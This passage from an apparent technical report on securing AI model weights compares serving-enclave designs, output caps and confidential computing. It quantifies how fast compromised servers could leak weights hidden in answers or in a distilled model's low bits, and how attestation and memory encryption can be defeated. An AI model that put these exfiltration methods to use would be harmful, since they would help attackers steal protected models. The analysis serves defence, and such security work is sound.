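The argument against isolation is strongest for a model whose abilities are all already on sale. It is much weaker for a model with dangerous abilities that the provider withholds from customers, and weaker still for one it has not released. The Next Web reports that the campaigns in Anthropic's September disclosure all targeted generally available models. Stolen weights would also be useful to a much wider group, including criminals who could run a finished model but not train one. An isolated network can also protect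 research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model, which Thiergart and colleagues list among the assets to protect. The answers customers receive don't normally contain either.

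## Separate enclaves for serving

A public service endangers a company's unreleased models and research code only if an attacker can reach them from the machines that serve customers. The company can block that route by giving the service its own enclave or by selling a different model. These choices also affect how quickly an attacker can copy the weights out after a break-in.

### What one break-in exposes

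The simplest arrangement is to serve customers from the enclave where the company trains and studies its models, with a guard on the only connection to the outside. The company can then release a new model without moving any files, and use idle serving chips for research at night. But this also brings strangers' prompts into the enclave. An attacker who takes over an inference server is already on the same network as the next model, the training code and the research results, and might be able to tamper with a model still in training.

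Research files are also much smaller than weights, so they take less time to leak. In the reference case, at 1 hidden bit per token, 10 GB of code and notes would leak in about two hours, compared with 8 days for the weights. Even with the hardware cap that makes leaking the weights take a year, 10 GB would leak in less than four days.

A separate serving enclave has its own copy of the finished weights and no network link to research. Staff bring in each new version on an encrypted disk. This fits the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which allows several Weight Enclaves but prohibits direct network connections between them. A 1 TB file fits on one disk, so the deliveries are a small burden. Once inside, a disk must never leave the enclave, because a compromised server could write the weights onto it. Researchers who want to study customers' conversations can collect them at the guards,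 which the text already passes through.

An attacker who breaks into the separate enclave can reach the model on sale but not its successor. The arrangement does not slow the theft of the model on sale.

The provider can also divide the service among many small enclaves, each with its own guards and hardware cap. Each enclave needs a complete copy of the weights to answer prompts, so an attacker inside any one of them can read the whole file, but must then get it out through a much narrower exit.

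The remaining option is to keep the protected model for internal use and sell access to a less sensitive one. The SL5 draft allows lower-risk models outside the Weight Enclaves but keeps the public off the SL5 Network, so the public model would have to run on a separate network. An attacker who broke into that network would get the less sensitive model. The protected model would not answer the public, so no one could smuggle its weights out hidden in public answers.

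Even this arrangement can let the protected weights leak. The company may well distil the weaker model from the protected one inside the isolated network and carry the result out on a disk. Suppose the weaker model has 50 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 100 GB. Malicious code could overwrite the two lowest bits of every parameter with pieces of the protected weights, probably with little effect on quality. Each release would carry 12.5 GB of them. The full 1 TB of protected weights would take 80 releases, but a copy compressed to a sixteenth of that size would take five. The company can destroy most of this hidden data by rounding the parameters on a separate machine before the disk leaves.

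The leak times below assume 1 hidden bit per token, a receiver who sees every answer, and 685 million tokens a day from each small enclave.

| Arrangement | What an attacker can reach after one break-in | Time to leak the protected weights | Main cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research enclave behind a guard | The model on sale, unreleased models, research code | 8 days | Strangers' prompts enter the research network |
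| One separate serving enclave | The model on sale | 8 days | Chips and premises that research can't share |
| 1,000 small serving enclaves | The model on sale | 32 years from one enclave | 1,000 sets of guards and caps |
| Weaker model on another network | The weaker model | No public answers to carry them | Customers don't get the best model |

A provider that serves a protected model should at least separate serving from research, because this greatly reduces the damage from a break-in and costs little compared with the chips. The case for many small enclaves is less clear.

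### Dividing the cap among 1,000 enclaves

At the 254 kbit/s cap worked out earlier, one link could carry the weights in a year or 685 million tokens of plain text in a day. With 1,000 enclaves, each behind such a link, the provider could send about 685 billion tokens a day without headers, or 69% of the reference service. The headers assumed earlier for blocks of 20 tokens would reduce this to 17% of the reference service, so the provider would need a very compact format.

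One compromised enclave takes a year to leak the model, even if it stops serving customers and sends only weights. With more compromised enclaves, the time is one year divided by their number, because each can send a different slice of the model. If the attacker controls all 1,000, each can send 1 GB, and the whole model leaks in under 9 hours. The enclaves don't need to communicate with each other, because the malicious code can use each enclave's serial number to choose its slice.

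| Compromised enclaves | Nothing but weights | Nothing but weights, compressed to a sixteenth | Natural-looking text (1 bit per token) | Text that passes a replay check (0.03 bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 23 days | 32 years | about 1,070 years |
| 10 | 37 days | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | 107 years |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 5.5 hours | 117 days | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 33 minutes | 12 days | 1.1 years |

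If all 1,000 enclaves sent gibberish, customers would notice within minutes and the provider could disconnect the enclaves. But the attack would take only 33 minutes, so a provider should have an automatic way to cut the links rather than wait for someone to decide. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to use natural-looking text, which would take 12 days.

Dividing the cap doesn't reduce the total data that can leave. The reference service would need 1,460 such enclaves, and together they could leak the weights in 6 hours, as fast as an undivided service that sends arbitrary characters. The division helps only if attackers can't compromise many enclaves at once.

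The provider would also need many enclaves to get much benefit. If it divided the same 685 billion tokens among ten, each would need a link of 25 Mbit/s, and an attacker who broke into one could copy out the whole file in less than four days.

### Why the enclaves might fall together

If each of 1,000 enclaves has an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year, the provider should expect about ten break-ins a year and is practically certain to have at least one. Even if all ten went unnoticed and overlapped, the attacker would need 37 days. Independent break-ins would almost never give an attacker hundreds of enclaves, so the division works well on these assumptions.

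Real enclaves would have much more in common. They would probably run the same inference program on the same kind of chip, behind the same model of guard. If a malicious prompt exploits a bug in one enclave, the attacker can resend it until the gateway has passed it to all of them. A tampered software update could reach every enclave in the same week. One administrator may hold passwords for many enclaves. A provider should therefore plan for the compromise of one enclave or of all of them, and give much less weight to cases where only some are compromised.

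Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The usual remedy is to use different designs, and the SL5 draft includes NIST's control on diversity (SC-29). Thiergart and colleagues apply it only to the encryption devices on links between facilities, where they require at least two devices from different suppliers in series, so that an attacker has to break every device to read the traffic.

Serving enclaves run in parallel, so varying their designs helps less. If the provider built four designs and used each for 250 enclaves, an attacker who found a flaw in one design could leak the file from those 250 in 35 hours. Four designs slow the attacker by a factor of four, however many enclaves there are, and the attacker can choose the weakest design. The provider would also have to maintain four sets of software and a matching verification server for each. NIST warns that the added complexity could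 lead to mistakes.

Using different suppliers helps more at the point where data leaves the enclave. If the inference server, the outbound guard and the hardware cap come from three suppliers, a flaw in the server doesn't disable the guard or the cap.

Enclaves that share hardware may not be isolated from each other. Some chips can be partitioned so that several customers use one chip without seeing each other's data. *PAGE404* (2026) broke this isolation on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip by exploiting the hardware that moves data between the chip's two kinds of memory. The reviewers noted that the attack did not recover a language model's inputs or outputs. A 1 TB model fills many chips, so a provider would have little reason to partition a chip, but it might want to put two enclaves on the same network switch. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that on NVIDIA's B300 systems,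 software on the host machine divides the switch among customers, who cannot yet verify that software. Small enclaves should each have their own chips, switches and host machines.

### The cost of guarding more enclaves

Splitting the service into more enclaves does not require more copies of the weights. On the assumptions used earlier for the cost of replay checks, the reference service needs about 6,900 groups of chips, each holding the full model in memory. One large enclave would keep all 6,900 copies behind a single boundary, while 1,000 small enclaves would hold about seven copies each. The extra cost of the small enclaves would therefore come mainly from the additional boundaries.

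Each boundary needs an inbound guard, an outbound guard and a cap, so 1,000 enclaves would need at least 2,000 guards, not counting spares. Most of these guards would be nearly idle, because a small enclave sends only about 400 blocks a second, each of 20 tokens, which is 4% of what the guard in the earlier example could check. About 40 outbound guards running at full capacity could handle the same text as the 1,000 needed here.

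Buildings and staff may cost more than the electronics. Thiergart and colleagues require the equipment to stand in "Red Zones", built to the standards for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure with radio shielding, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Two people with the company's highest clearance must be present at all times. The draft does not specify whether a Weight Enclave needs its own building, room or only rack.

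The number of staff depends heavily on whether enclaves can share a Red Zone. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about eight and a half full-time jobs. If 1,000 enclaves could stand as separate racks in one Red Zone, the company could meet this rule with nine people. If each enclave needed its own Red Zone, the company would need about 8,400. The larger staff would also give a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe or threaten.

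The only plausible way to run 1,000 enclaves is therefore as racks in one hall. But those racks would share power, cooling, staff and an entrance, so one corrupt custodian could reach many of them. Most providers would probably do better to spend their money on one or a few well-guarded serving enclaves than on 1,000 small ones, and to put any savings towards replay checks.

### How confidential computing releases the weights

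Confidential computing is meant to make a break-in harder, whereas a cap limits the damage after one. It uses a protected area of the chip whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. Engineers call this area a trusted execution environment or a secure enclave. The second name is confusing because this kind of enclave is part of a machine, not a network.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how the weights get into the protected area without becoming readable anywhere else on the machine. (Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.)

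1. The company encrypts the finished weights and stores the encrypted file. A key server, which does little except guard keys, holds the key.
2. The inference machine starts up. Its hardware computes hashes of the start-up code, the operating system and the inference program. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it. The hardware puts the hashes and the public key into a document and signs it. This is attestation, hardware proof of which code is running.
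4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved programs. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it over.
5. The program recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer prompts.

AI chips complicate the last step because they are separate from the machine's main processor. In the safer design, only the AI chip can use the key, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. In the other design, a protected area on the main processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to a protected area on the AI chip, so the security of the weights depends on both processors.

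Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the encrypted weight file can stay in ordinary cloud storage, since nobody can read it without the key. This would be dangerous for a service that relies on an output cap. The protected program has to receive the key, and, as with a stolen backup, an attacker who has copied the encrypted file needs only the key to read it. The cap can't stop the key from leaking, because a 254 kbit/s link can carry a 256-bit key in about a millisecond.

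The provider should therefore keep the encrypted copies inside the serving enclave, guarded as closely as the readable ones. Giving each enclave its own key also helps, because a leaked key then opens only that enclave's file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one key for too many copies. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights. RAND's top levels call for keys that the protected area generates itself and never releases, which in practice puts the key server inside that area. The paper notes that this is difficult on some current systems because their protected areas have no permanent storage.

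Companies that sell confidential computing disagree about how much it slows a service down. Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Yin and Wang of Phala Network measured a loss of 13–27% and, in one test, recovered 57% of it by changing a single setting.

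The loss occurs mainly when data moves between the main processor and the AI chip, because the data has to be encrypted and the transfers can no longer overlap. The AI chip's calculations run at nearly full speed. For the reference service, a 3% loss means about 210 additional groups of chips, and a 27% loss means about 2,550. Only the first is easy to afford, so the provider would have to tune its software carefully. Both papers measured only speed, not whether the protection holds against an attacker.

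### Why attestation doesn't close the output channel

Attestation shows that a machine loaded the approved program, but that program may still have bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an error in the code that reads incoming data could let an attacker run their own instructions inside the protected area. Such an attack happens after the hardware has computed the hashes and the key server has released the key. A second attestation might not reveal it either, because the attacker's instructions can sit in working memory that the hashes don't cover. The compromised program can then hide the weights in its answers while the hardware protects it from inspection.

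An attacker can also get malicious code approved by controlling the build system, which turns source code into the file that the machine runs. The attacker can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source, and the company will then compute the altered file's hash and put it on the approved list. To prevent this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties build the program independently and check that their files are identical. This catches tampering at one site but not a mistake in the shared source code.

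If the provider fixes a bug but leaves the old program on the key server's list, an attacker can load the old version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the bug. The provider therefore has to remove each flawed version from the list. A provider with 1,000 enclaves has to update them all first or lose part of its service.

Thiergart and colleagues identify a subtler problem, which they call a composition attack. The main processor instructs an AI chip to carry out a long series of small operations. One approved operation might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might prepare numbers for output. Both are necessary and harmless on their own, but a compromised main processor could use the first to copy weights to where the answer should be and the second to send them out.

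The draft gives two possible remedies. One is to have the chip's own firmware check that operations arrive in an approved order, without relying on the main processor, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. The other is for the company to merge the small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no mechanism against these attacks, and they list the feasibility of both remedies as an open question.

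Even if one of them worked, the inference program would still need permission to send words to customers. A flawed program can encode the weights in those words without performing any forbidden operation. Confidential computing therefore makes a compromise less likely but cannot replace the cap or the replay check.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a physical attack on this kind of hardware using a device built for less than $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data that passes between them. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

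The data is encrypted, but the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The team first recorded the ciphertexts of the values that a program uses to compute a digital signature. They then watched which of these the program fetched while it signed a document, and used that to work out the secret signing key. With a key taken from a fully updated Intel system, they could forge attestation for any program.

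They also passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA chip in another computer as their own, so a remote customer would have believed that an AI program was running under protection when it was not. The attack illustrates the draft's criticism that current AI chips rely on the main processor. It followed two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, within weeks, according to The Hacker News (2025).

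One of the systems the team attacked was Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all kept the same master key in protected memory. The team extracted a private key from one machine, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data. A service with many enclaves would face a similar risk if they all shared a key.

Intel told the team that a software update cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protection and leave physical security to whoever runs the building. Buyers may still believe that the protection covers these attacks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is false for the servers that Chuang and colleagues tested.

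An AI company that runs its own buildings is in a better position than a blockchain whose members keep the machines at home, because its key server can accept only processors on a list of those installed in its buildings. Chuang and colleagues suggest this defence, which makes a forged attestation from an unlisted machine fail. A corrupt technician could still use a soldering iron to tamper with a listed machine if left alone with it for a few hours. The rule that two people must always be present is meant to prevent this.

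Published accounts also disagree about what the newest AI chips protect. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says NVIDIA's H100 leaves its own memory and the links between chips unprotected, and that the later B100 encrypts both. Yin and Wang say the memory on these chips is protected by access controls, not encryption. Access controls stop other software from reading the memory, but they may not stop someone who opens the chip's package and taps the wires. A provider that plans for physical attacks should confirm with NVIDIA whether the memory is encrypted before buying.

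### Models on classified networks

Governments already run commercial models on isolated networks, but the users are on those networks too. In May 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for use by American intelligence agencies. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a group of models for agencies that work with classified information.

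In such an installation, the weights cross the network boundary only once, when they are brought in. Employees with security clearances send prompts from computers on the same network, and the answers stay there. If a compromised server hid pieces of the weights in its answers, one of those employees would have to collect them and carry them out of the building. The agency can search bags, ban phones and check who prints what, but a public service cannot impose these controls on its customers.

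A commercial guide by damocelj shows that the model itself needs little from outside the network. It describes a Microsoft cluster that is isolated but not classified. An intermediate machine downloads the weights and copies them to a private storage folder, and the cluster loads them from there. Drivers and updates need similar preparation, and the guide calls installing chip drivers manually complex and time-consuming. This work is inconvenient for the staff but doesn't prevent them from serving a model.

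The trust problem is also different, because the company's weights are in a building it doesn't control and the customer has secrets the company must not see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this situation among the uses of confidential computing, which could let the customer run the model without being able to read its weights. But the customer has unlimited physical access to the machines, which is the one condition that the attack in *TEE.fail* requires. In practice, a company that installs its model at an agency depends mainly on contracts, the law and the agency's own security. Each installation also adds another complete copy of the weights, and a thief will target the least protected site.

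These deployments are good evidence that a commercial model can work without the internet and that staff can keep it up to date. They don't test a guard that takes prompts from anonymous users, or a limit on answers that leave the network. They also involve much less text than a public service. If 10,000 agency employees each ask 20 questions a day and each answer is 500 tokens, the answers total 100 million tokens a day, or 0.01% of the reference service. A single 254 kbit/s link could carry nearly seven times as much.
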